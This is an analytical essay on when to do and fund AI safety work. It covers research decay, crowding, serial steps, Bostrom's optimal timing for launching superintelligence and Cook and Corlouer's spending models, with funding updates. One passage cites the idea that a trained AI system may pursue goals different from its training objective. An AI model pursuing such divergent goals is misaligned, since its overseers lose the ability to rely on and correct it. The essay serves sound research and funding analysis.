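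Hanson doesn't reject this entirely. In his later post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he doesn't object to groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios. He complains only that so many of the people who think seriously about the long-term future treat one such scenario as the default. His case for waiting relied on his forecast in the 2019 interview that AI was probably at least a century away, and that forecast now looks poor. He had also said that people should build a field when the time left until they need it is about as long as the field takes to build. By that test, anyone who now expects advanced AI within a decade should start building the field immediately.

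Nearsightedness can also support a riskier plan. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists, among the objections to slowing down, the argument that safety work is probably best done just before anyone builds the dangerous system. On this argument, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. The plan relies on developers recognising that point and being able to stop. If they can't do both, the most valuable period for research may be very short or may never come.

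### How early AI safety research has aged

Nobody has measured δ for AI safety, but people who have worked in the field for years have given their opinions. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Four criticised safety research, mostly past research, as too theoretical. Two singled out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early safety organisation, for relying too much on idealised models such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfectly rational agent. One interviewee, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, said that the theory-only projects of the past "did not work that well".

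Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by pointing out that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best researchers could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. The lack of models explains why researchers chose theory over experiments, but Ord had advised spending most of those years on recruitment and other preparation instead of research. If theory was the best research available and still achieved little, that is evidence for Ord's advice.

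The interviews are weak evidence, however, because McLean could not arrange to speak to anyone from MIRI. They also don't show how much the field would have grown without its early research. Some safety researchers do think most of the field's past work is worth at most a tenth as much as work done close to the danger, much as Ord had guessed. If research lost nine-tenths of its value over ten years instead of 25, δ would be about 0.23.

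Richard Ngo takes a more favourable view of early theory in the retrospective *What just happened?*. His example is the idea that a trained system may have goals that differ from the objective its developers trained it on. That idea is now so familiar that people find it hard to appreciate how new it was. If Ngo is right, people looking back will tend to undervalue the most successful early work, because its conclusions now seem obvious.

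Ngo also holds that agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, is the only branch of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. In the comments, one of the first people to work on it disagreed. They saw little connection with the AI systems now under development and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. Another commenter argued that theory often has to wait for engineering, citing steam engines, which came more than a century before thermodynamics. Someone else objected that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat. But Black learned about heat from experiments, and AI safety researchers lacked that kind of evidence in 2014.

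The early safety research that held up best was based on the assumption that future AI would resemble existing systems. In the second part of *What just happened?*, Ngo credits the researcher Paul Christiano with planning for "prosaic" AI, which developers would build without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Christiano and others trained AI systems with human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. They began with simple behaviours in toy environments and later applied the method to language models. OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

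That research clearly stayed relevant, but Ngo argues that it also sped up AI development by helping to make ChatGPT a success, which drew many billions of dollars into AI. He does not claim to know whether the speed-up was bad for the world. Christiano has argued that the method wasn't very important for ChatGPT. If Ngo is right about the speed-up, the formula above leaves out a possible loss of research time, because its deadline doesn't depend on research. In a field of 3,000 people, a result that brings the deadline forward by one week removes about 58 researcher-years of safety work.

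The size of the loss also depends on when the lost time would have come. If a breakthrough arrives a week early and progress then continues at its old pace, researchers lose a week from the period before the breakthrough, when they knew less and had worse tools. If the breakthrough attracts enough money to speed up all later progress, they also lose time close to the deadline, when their work would have been most useful.

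## When extra researchers cannot replace extra years

When a field of 3,000 people loses a week, it loses 58 researcher-years of work. A donor could replace them by paying 58 more people for a year, but the field might still end up behind, because the newcomers may duplicate what others are doing and some research has steps that must be done in order. A count of researcher-years doesn't capture these problems, since a hundred people working for one year and one person working for a hundred years give the same total.

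### Crowding

Returns fall when researchers use up the easy problems, but also when too many people work at the same time. Two teams make the same discovery, or half of a group's week goes on telling the other half what it has done. Economists usually write this as

progress per year ∝ N^λ

where N is the number of people working at once and λ is the exponent on research effort in Jones's model of AI software. If λ is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41 per cent more.

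Suppose a project would take 100 people ten years, and λ is 0.5, so yearly progress is the square root of the number of people. They make 10 units of progress a year, so the project needs 100 units. Finishing in two and a half years requires 40 units a year, which takes 1,600 people. The project then uses 4,000 researcher-years instead of 1,000. In general, finishing c times sooner takes c^(1/λ) times as many people.

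| λ | People needed to finish in 2.5 years | Researcher-years used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 635 | 1,590 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| 0.25 | 25,600 | 64,000 |

Crowding is temporary, unlike the loss of easy problems. If a field shrinks from 1,000 people to 10, the easy problems are still gone, but the crowding disappears. With λ at 0.5, an extra person then adds ten times as much as before. A funder with 1,000 researcher-years to allocate therefore makes more progress by spreading them over time. A staff of 100 working for ten years makes 100 units of progress, while a staff of 400 working only for the last two and a half years makes 50.

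Crowding also weakens the case for favouring early deadlines. If a field's staff grows at a rate g, its yearly progress grows only at λg, so a late deadline has a smaller lead in accumulated work. In the example with deadlines three and twelve years away, if the field has always grown by 25 per cent a year and λ is 0.5, the early deadline's advantage falls from a factor of 7.45 to 2.7.

### Why λ is hard to measure

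The best-known account of crowding comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to stop and train the newcomers, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Some tasks also can't be divided. An extra person can therefore do harm in the short run, whereas the formula gives every extra person at least a small positive value. But newcomers eventually finish their training, so Brooks's law is a better guide to the last months before a deadline than to a decade of research.

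Data on whole fields rarely isolate λ, because when effort grows steadily, they show only the ratio of λ to β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. A field with λ and β both equal to 1 would have the same long-run growth as a field with both equal to 0.5. But finishing the same work in a quarter of the time would take no extra researcher-years in the first field and four times as many in the second. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for AI software give only the ratio. The square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in young scientific disciplines would fit a λ of 0.5, but also a field that was running out of easy discoveries. Separating the two explanations would take a sudden change in staffing while everything else stayed the same.

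λ may not be constant either. A discussion of the economics of AI from the research group Epoch AI points to writing and the internet, both of which made it easier for people to work together at a distance. AI might relieve the same bottleneck much faster if developers can build larger integrated minds instead of adding separate workers. A forecast with a fixed λ would then be too pessimistic.

### Chains of dependent steps

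The serial depth of a problem is the number of steps that people must take one after another, however many people work on it. *A note about differential technological development* gives a toy model of a problem that needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 come in separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and adding people does not shorten a chain. If advanced AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves only 24, too few to finish the chains, even if all 900 person-years of divisible work get done in exchange. The model is deliberately simple, but the note predicts that serial time will be a key resource in AI alignment.

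The cheapest plan in this model needs only four people to start within the first year, and the other 180 can wait until year 21. If the four start two years late, a million recruits in year 20 can't make up for the delay.

When some of the work is serial, λ falls as a group grows. Suppose a project has ten years of steps that must be done in order, then 90 researcher-years of work that people can divide freely. N people finish it in 10 + 90/N years, so one person takes 100 years, ten people take 19 and a hundred take 10.9. The speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.72 when going from one person to ten, but only 0.24 when going from ten to a hundred.

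Extra researchers can sometimes shorten a series of steps that would normally be done in order. If each of five steps has two possible results, and the result decides what the next step should be, separate teams can work on every possible version of every step at once. That takes 31 projects instead of five, and it finishes in a fifth of the time. It works only if somebody can list the possible results in advance, which is least likely in research where each step is a new idea.

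When research steps must be done in order, the harm from starting late depends on when the deadline might fall. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any time in the next 30 years and the chain of steps takes 15. Starting today gives a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, and starting a year from now gives about 47 per cent. Adding researchers later cannot recover the lost three points, but today's researchers can leave a task that would take 15 people one year to a larger future field. A 15-year chain is useless if the deadline is three years away, so the reason to start one soon is that the deadline may come late.

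### Is safety research more serial than AI research?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that slower economic growth would probably improve the odds of a good outcome from AI. He thought the outcome depended on a race between "Friendly AI", whose goals would stay good for people as it improved itself, and AI without that property. If Friendly AI lost, he thought the most likely reason would be that its theory required many steps that had to be done in sequence. That work looked to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, whereas other developers could assemble an AI from many separately made pieces and rely more on raw computing power, so faster growth would help them more. Yudkowsky preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. He did not recommend campaigning against growth, and asked only whether a conscientious person should avoid or seize chances to speed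 it up.

The argument needs a difference between the two fields. Suppose growth multiplies the staff of both by m, and AI arrives once researchers have made a fixed amount of progress. The wait shrinks by a factor of m^λ, with λ for AI research, while yearly safety progress rises by m^λ, with λ for safety research. Safety progress by the deadline therefore changes by

m^(λ for safety − λ for AI).

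If the exponents are equal, growth only makes the same race happen sooner, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. If λ is 0.5 for safety and 0.75 for AI, doubling both staffs leaves 16 per cent less safety progress by the deadline. With the earlier range of difficulties, from 10 to 100,000, that lowers the chance of success by about 1.9 percentage points. This loss is small for a doubling of both staffs, but serial chains like the 25-year ones could make it much larger.

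Another critic counted the claims that the argument depends on, gave none of them more than an even chance, and put the chance that all of them were true below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable, even a Moon landing, by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. That is a fair reply to the arithmetic, but Yudkowsky still has to show that general growth speeds up AI in particular. Computing had advanced quickly while much of the economy stagnated. Slower growth might also make people less cooperative and more willing to take technological risks.

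An early reply accepted the other assumptions but disputed the link between growth and parallel work. If the population stays the same, growth means that each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would have had to do in parallel. Growth is then more like slowing time down than speeding it up, because driverless cars and better coffee lids leave people more hours to think.

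The reply is right if growth makes each researcher faster, but wrong if growth mainly pays for more researchers and computers. Even in the first case, faster work only removes the harm. If everyone in both fields works twice as fast, the deadline comes in half the time and the same amount of safety work is done by then. Safety benefits only if something else holds AI research back, such as experiments that take months on any computer.

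In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano appeared to reject the premise that safety research is harder to divide among many people. The experimental work that has since become common supports his view, because different teams can test different models and remedies at the same time. Having ten times as many people is also more likely to bring several times as much progress in a small field than in a large, well-funded one, which may have exhausted that gain. So in 2013, extra staff could have sped up safety research more than AI research, even if the theory of Friendly AI involved longer chains of steps that had to be done in order. Yudkowsky's premise is much more plausible if success depends on a deep theory than if it comes from many separate tests and repairs.

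### What a year of delay is worth

A later deadline gives researchers more time as well as more total effort. If returns are logarithmic and total effort grows at a steady rate g, each extra year before the deadline adds g/w to the chance of success, where w is the width of the box. With 25 per cent annual growth and a box from 10 to 100,000, each year adds 0.223/9.21, or about 2.4 percentage points, whether the deadline moves from year 3 to year 4 or from year 12 to year 13.

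This depends on growth continuing. If the field starts with 4,000 researcher-years and adds a constant 1,000 a year, a fourth year adds about 1.4 points and a thirteenth adds only 0.7. A delay adds nothing if safety research stops during it.

Someone with a year to spare might use it for research or for trying to delay the deadline, both of which raise total effort. If the field will be doing R researcher-years of work a year when the deadline arrives, a delay of 1/R of a year adds one researcher-year. This holds for any curve from effort to success. In the growing field, R is about 1,740 at the three-year deadline and 13,000 at the twelve-year one. A year spent on delay therefore does more than a year spent on research if it postpones the three-year deadline by more than five hours on average, or the twelve-year deadline by more than 40 minutes.

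Allowing for nearsightedness at the yearly rate implied by Ord's guess lowers that bar, cutting the five hours to 3.8 and the 40 minutes to 14. Crowding lowers it too, because a delay gives everyone more time without adding researchers. If λ is 0.5, crowding halves the bar for a researcher who joins just before the deadline.

Serial work further lowers the value of an extra researcher relative to extra time. Suppose success needs both a finished chain of steps and enough divisible work. The chain has a 60 per cent chance of being ready by the deadline, and each extra year adds five points to that. The divisible work has a 50 per cent chance of being enough, and each extra year adds the usual 2.4 points. If the two are independent, a year of delay raises the overall chance of success by about 4 points, of which 1.5 come from divisible work. An extra researcher can contribute only to the divisible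 work, so five hours of delay are now worth about 2.7 researcher-years instead of one.

The five-hour average is small partly because it includes attempts that backfire. If a year of campaigning has a 60 per cent chance of delaying AI by ten hours and a 40 per cent chance of hastening it by ten, the expected delay is only two hours. A pause may push development into secret or military projects, or let computing power build up and produce a sudden jump when the pause ends. Delay, unlike research, also means that people who might have benefited from the technology die waiting for it.

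### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs that cost against the gain in safety. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence went well and kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would give people a higher life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97 per cent.

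The choice of date is more interesting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, and s the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The launch date that maximises life expectancy is

t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. An equivalent rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

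| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits come when progress is slow but not negligible. If it is fast, researchers soon finish the job, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. (The paper prints 14.3 years where the table above has 31.4. A reader who reran the model for the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found the slip, and the formula agrees with the reader.)

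The short waits depend partly on the simplifying assumption that a constant one in 40 people, or 2.5 per cent, die every year. The current rate is lower because most people alive are not yet old. The paper's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76 per cent a year of a world population of 8.2 billion. If the death rate stayed at that level, the best wait for a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year would be about 11 years instead of eight months. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so the best wait should lie between the two.

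The results are just as sensitive to how safety improves. Under the logarithmic curve, with 25 per cent growth, each year adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of success. If failure means that everyone dies, then by Bostrom's simplest measure, waiting is worthwhile until that chance exceeds 99 per cent. With 10 per cent growth, each year adds one point, and waiting stops being worthwhile at about 44 per cent. When he discounts later years of life by 3 per cent a year and counts life after a successful launch as twice as good, the 99 per cent threshold falls to 72 per cent.

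In a later version of the model, Bostrom lets safety progress speed up and then slow down. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners, and in one scenario the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. Once they have the real system, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then, as returns diminish, 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent from then on. At these rates, the first 1.3 years with the real system reduce the risk by 48 per cent, as much as almost 13 years of earlier work.

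Suppose AGI is five years away in that scenario and launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk. The risk falls to 39 per cent by the time AGI exists, and the best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years, which lowers it to 20 per cent. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, with a final risk of 26 per cent. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this policy of building AGI quickly and then pausing before launch.

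Many of the pauses he recommends last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years. Those are the points where the assumed rate of progress drops, so the lengths mostly reflect his assumptions about the phases. The model also makes safety depend on the time elapsed in each phase and has no term for the number of researchers. If the remaining problem included steps that had to be done in order and took ten years, the burst of progress would be smaller, and hurrying through the years before AGI would lose time that those steps needed.

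### Counting only people alive today

All these results come from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. This restriction has a large effect on the value of delay. If AI is delayed by a year, some people alive today lose their chance of a very long life. If thousands of later generations also count, that loss is small compared with a slight increase in the chance that they will exist. Bostrom left an analysis that includes future generations for later work, and wrote that his conclusions do not by themselves support any particular policy.

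In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first, since policymakers may act on this one before the other appears. He also thinks the model misdescribes the people it does count, because most of them care about more than their own well-being and few would accept a substantial risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. At a minimum, he would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss.

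Readers of the forum version made the same point with an example. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also represent the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then score the same as one with a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. Most people would find the first appalling, yet the second is worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He defended the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible ethics that is worth working out separately.

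The reader who found the error in the table also tested how much the premise matters. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, purely selfish people would do best to launch after eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of all future generations would wait about 11 years and expect to live for another 1,008. If they would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case that Bostrom's table covers.

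## How fast to spend when the deadline is uncertain

A foundation that funds safety research has to decide when to spend its money. Unspent money earns a return, so waiting lets the foundation buy more research in total. But any money left when the deadline arrives will have bought no research. Spending it all this year would also waste some of it, because a field can absorb only so much at once before grants go to weaker projects or merely push up salaries.

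Suppose the foundation earns 7 per cent a year after inflation, so its money almost doubles in ten years. If AI has an even chance of arriving within those ten years, the foundation has only an even chance of using the larger sum in time, so the gain and the loss from waiting almost cancel. It should spend sooner if the return is 3 per cent and wait if it is 15 per cent.

### The funder's choice in equations

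Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, treat everyone who funds AI safety as a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The simplest version of their model has three equations:

dM/dt = iM − x

dK/dt = x^0.3

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − K₀)))

M is the funder's money in millions of dollars, i is the yearly return on it, and x is the amount spent per year. K is the stock of research. Q is the chance of success if AGI arrives when the stock is K. It follows an S-curve that reaches 50 per cent at K₀, and s sets how sharply the curve rises. Since the arrival date is uncertain, the funder averages over all of them:

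overall chance of success = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t.

This section calls the 0.3 in the second equation the spending exponent. It determines how much research increases with a year's spending, as the crowding exponent λ does for the number of people, and is separate from the steepness η. With a spending exponent of 0.3, doubling a year's spending produces 1.23 times as much research. Doing the same research in half the time takes ten times as much money per year and five times as much altogether. Cook guessed the 0.3 and put a 90 per cent probability on the exponent being between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.6, halving the time would raise the total cost by only about 60 per cent.

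To find the best spending path, Cook and Corlouer use optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path instead of a single number. The method assigns two values to each date. The value of an extra dollar falls over time at the rate of return, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow. The value of an extra unit of research is the sum, over all later arrival dates, of each date's probability times the slope of the S-curve at that date. On the best path, the last dollar spent in any year adds as much to the chance of success as it would if the funder saved it.

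A special case has a simple answer. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in every year that it hasn't yet arrived, and each unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success, the funder should always spend the same share of the remaining money:

yearly share = (arrival rate − 0.3 × return) / 0.7

With a 10 per cent return, the share is about 3 per cent at an arrival rate of 5 per cent a year, 10 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent, and 24 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent. So a small change in beliefs about the deadline has a large effect on how fast to spend.

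The full model has no such formula, so Cook and Corlouer solve it numerically. It adds a second stock, influence over the companies that develop AI, with a spending exponent of 0.2. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research loses about 3 per cent of its value a year, which corresponds to a nearsightedness rate δ of 0.03. This is between the 0.012 that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues implied and the 0.09 that follows from Ord's guess.

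### The rates for 2022 to 2030

Cook and Corlouer ran the full model for three median AGI arrival dates and three difficulty levels, which they defined mainly by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The table gives the average share of capital the best plan spends each year between 2022 and 2030.

| Chance of success in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
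|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders at the time were spending at most 3 per cent a year of the money they had for AI risk, an estimate Cook and Corlouer based on the two largest. Open Philanthropy, for instance, had spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for that purpose.

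The best plan beats spending a constant 4 per cent a year by between 1.6 and 39 per cent, depending on the case. It usually beats spending only the returns by 5 to 15 per cent. These gains are relative, so a 15 per cent gain would raise a 30 per cent chance of success to 34.5 per cent. The second gain is small partly because the model starts with capital growing by 20 per cent a year, so a funder who spends only the returns already spends a fifth of the capital in the first year.

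The amount of money matters more than the exact schedule. In one set of runs, $4 billion gave a 32 per cent overall chance of success, after a small discount for other catastrophes. Half as much gave 22 per cent and ten times as much gave 67 per cent. The richest funder also spent a much larger share of its money each year, because it had enough to aim directly for the steep part of the S-curve.

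Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random. The best constant spending rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best plan with one change of pace was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. The simulation used few samples and allowed for some last-minute spending, which probably lowered the rates. The results still support spending faster than funders did in 2022, but they give someone unsure of the inputs little reason to spend 25 or 35 per cent a year.

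A second model by Cook and Corlouer separates capacity that grows, such as skills, trust and money, from direct work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety ideas to current systems. If the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, the funder should turn 5 to 10 per cent of this capacity into direct work each year. For the later dates, the figure is at most about 3 per cent. Direct work peaks after the most likely arrival date because capacity is still growing faster at that point than the chance of AGI arriving is falling.

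### When to bet on a late or an early date

In the hard row of the table, the best rate falls from 35 per cent to less than 10 per cent as the median moves from 2030 to 2040. The S-curve explains most of this. When success is unlikely, a little more research hardly helps, so the funder does best to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

Sometimes saving is best even if AGI will probably arrive soon. In Cook and Corlouer's example, the median arrival date is 2030, but the chance of success today is only 0.1 per cent. An extra unit of research raises that chance by 0.01 percentage points now, but by 2.5 points once it has reached 50 per cent. The funder therefore accepts that it will probably fail if AGI comes early, and saves in case AGI comes late. This works only if other catastrophes are unlikely in the meantime and research can largely replace influence,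 which will be expensive by then.

That conclusion relies on two doubtful assumptions. The first is a logistic S-curve, which gives increasing returns to research until the chance of success reaches 50 per cent. For somebody who doesn't know a problem's difficulty to within a factor of a thousand, returns stop increasing almost at once. The second is a low spending exponent, which makes slow research far cheaper than fast research. In the three-equation version, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 50 per cent takes about $2 billion a year for seven years, or $16 million a year for thirty. Few research funders would accept that trade-off, and a higher exponent would weaken the case for giving up on early dates.

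By contrast, with a median deadline of 2050 and medium difficulty, the funder should spend quickly if influence is essential and will soon fade or become too expensive to buy. Cook and Corlouer think this case deserves more study because the opportunity to act on it will disappear.

Cook and Corlouer also varied how the existing stock of research affects the cost of more. In the serial version, a given amount of spending produces 29 per cent less research once the stock has doubled, because a few hard problems hold up the rest. In the parallel version, it produces 41 per cent more, because researchers have split the work into pieces that many people can do. In both versions, the best spending rate is faster than in the neutral one. The parallel result makes sense because early research makes later research cheaper, but they had not expected the serial result and did not explain it. Even in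 their serial version, a rich funder can buy progress at any speed, which would be impossible if the work were a chain of steps that took a fixed time.

### Warning periods

A funder warned that AGI was, say, six months away could spend heavily before it arrived. Cook and Corlouer call such a warning a "fire alarm" and leave it out of their main results. If funders can spend 10 per cent of their money during a six-month warning, the value of the best plan rises by 36 per cent. If they can spend 20 per cent during a one-year warning, it rises by 56 per cent.

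In the model, the prospect of a warning also raises spending before the warning arrives. Late spending may make it possible to reach the steep part of the S-curve, which makes earlier research more valuable too.

These figures are unreliable, however, because they depend on the unit in which money is measured. The spending exponent for research is 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, and the equations have no constant to convert one kind of output into the other. Measuring money in dollars instead of millions of dollars therefore makes research after the warning 32 times less productive relative to earlier research. The economist Philip Trammell pointed out this fault, and Cook later conceded that this part of the model was "subtly problematic" but had not computed corrected results. Cook guessed that capital most likely won't be useful in the final period, so funders should give more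 aggressively now.

Practical problems support that doubt. By then only a few people inside the leading company may have the access needed for useful research, and the company may distrust outsiders. A funder may also be unable to sell shares in time, or may suspect a false alarm. But everyone will have a much clearer idea of what the AI is like.

### Why a simpler model gives lower rates

Michael Dickens, a writer on philanthropy, built a simpler model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5 per cent a year. The funder decides once a decade how much to spend, and research has to reach an unknown threshold before AGI arrives, or everyone dies. If the median arrival date is around 2050, spending peaks at about 3 per cent a year. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1 per cent a year. If it is a decade away, the funder spends 5 per cent a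 year in the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that.

In both models, funders therefore spend faster when AGI is nearer, but for an early arrival their rates differ by a factor of five or more. Most of the gap probably comes from the funders' different goals. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about success, so money left over when AGI arrives is wasted. In Dickens's model, a funder who survives gets a benefit equal to the logarithm of the remaining money. In an earlier draft of that model without this benefit, the funder spent a much larger share of the money each decade, and in some conditions all of it.

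The benefit also depends on the unit of money. A funder who starts with 1,000 units and spends half of them on research keeps 90 per cent of the benefit of surviving, so the research is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by more than 11 per cent. If the same fortune is counted in smaller units, as 1,000,000, a 5 per cent rise is enough. The model can show that nearer deadlines call for faster spending, but no one should plan around 5 per cent as a ceiling.

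Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so a funder can wait and then spend heavily in one decade without losing efficiency. With a spending exponent of 0.3, the same delay would make the spending much less efficient, which is another reason for Cook and Corlouer's funder to start sooner.

### One funder among many

A real donor controls only part of the money, and other people do research that no philanthropist pays for. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is how poorly it handles this outside research, especially if AGI is far away. They suggest that a funder's spending schedule hardly matters if there is a lot of outside research. The schedule may then barely change the overall chance of success, but each dollar can still do several times as much good at one date as at another.

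*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) argues that a patient philanthropist, who gives future benefits almost the same weight as present ones, should usually invest most of their money instead of spending it now. If less patient donors are already spending, the patient one should often invest everything, because those donors will leave less money for later.

In AI safety, the order may be reversed, with most of the money still to come. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman argued in December 2025 that if Anthropic employees were about to give large sums to the charities he supported, his own donations would do more good before that money arrived. Kaufman and Trammell's donor both aim to give when others give least.

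The recent growth of Coefficient Giving shows how large the effect could be. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected commitments of more than $1 billion in 2026. If all safety funding grew in proportion and the spending exponent was 0.3, an extra dollar in 2024 bought about 3.5 times as much research as an extra dollar in 2026. A donor who waited from 2024 to 2026 would have had to earn 87 per cent a year to fund the same amount of extra research. This assumes that the supply of good projects did not change, but Coefficient Giving reports that it is finding many more that it wants to fund.

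Cook and Corlouer also assume that spending cannot affect when AGI arrives. They thought this assumption mattered little if AGI was going to arrive early, because funders had little power to delay it.

### What has happened to the inputs since 2022

The model has around 40 inputs that the user can set. Cook spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, sometimes only five, and several are now out of date.

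The estimate of starting capital was one of the first assumptions to fail. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion held by donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and assumed that about 15 per cent of it, or at least $4 billion, was for AI safety. More than half of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, weeks after they published. Charities lost grants they had counted on, and, according to Transformer, some had to return money they had already received. Excluding Bankman-Fried's fortune, the capital had grown by 6 or 7 per cent a year since 2015, not 21 per cent.

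In the model, the best spending rate is lower when the funder's money grows more slowly. The simple formula above gives the opposite result, because a lower return makes saving less attractive. The results probably differ because the S-curve flattens at the top. A funder whose money grows quickly will eventually have more than the problem needs, so it can afford to spend early.

Forecasts of the arrival date have changed too. In October 2022, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040. Coefficient Giving now writes that many experts think transformative AI may come within the next few years. An even chance of arrival within three years corresponds to an arrival rate of 23 per cent a year. With that rate and a 10 per cent return, the simple formula gives a spending rate of 29 per cent.

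Actual spending is harder to express as a rate. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts their wealth at about $11 billion, plus roughly $10 billion in their foundation. It reports that they gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, which is about 3 per cent of the total across all causes, even though they want to give the money away as quickly as they can. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including money from other donors, and about a third of it went to AI safety. If a third of the couple's $21 billion is meant for AI safety, AI safety commitments came to 5 per cent of that third in 2025 and will reach 14 per cent in 2026. These percentages somewhat overstate the rate of spending, because some grants cover several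 years and some of the money came from other donors.

On that rough estimate, the largest funder has raised its spending rate from the low levels of 2022 to about what the model gives for a median arrival date of 2040, still well below the rates for a median of 2030. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on spending faster. It also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more to them than money that arrives in two years.

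Much more money may be coming. Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which makes its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their stakes worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 15 per cent of that went to AI safety, the share that Cook and Corlouer assumed for donors in 2022, safety would get $17 billion, four times the model's starting capital. But many employees can't sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and nobody knows which causes the donors will choose. *We need unhobbled donors* notes that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion without setting a date for spending it.

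That post urges donors to give early, arguing that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political opportunities close, recruits need time to learn and new organisations need years to earn trust. It suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against their future giving. Cook and Corlouer's model does not allow borrowing, because the funder's money can never fall below zero, but borrowing is attractive to donors whose wealth will arrive late.

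The new fortunes are also risky. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter quoted an AI model's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Adding a 10 per cent chance of such a loss to the simple formula raises the best spending rate by about three percentage points. But a crash would probably also mean slower AI progress, and another commenter suggested that safety funding would then be worth much less. If so, funders would lose money mainly when it is least useful, which makes the risk a weaker reason to spend quickly.

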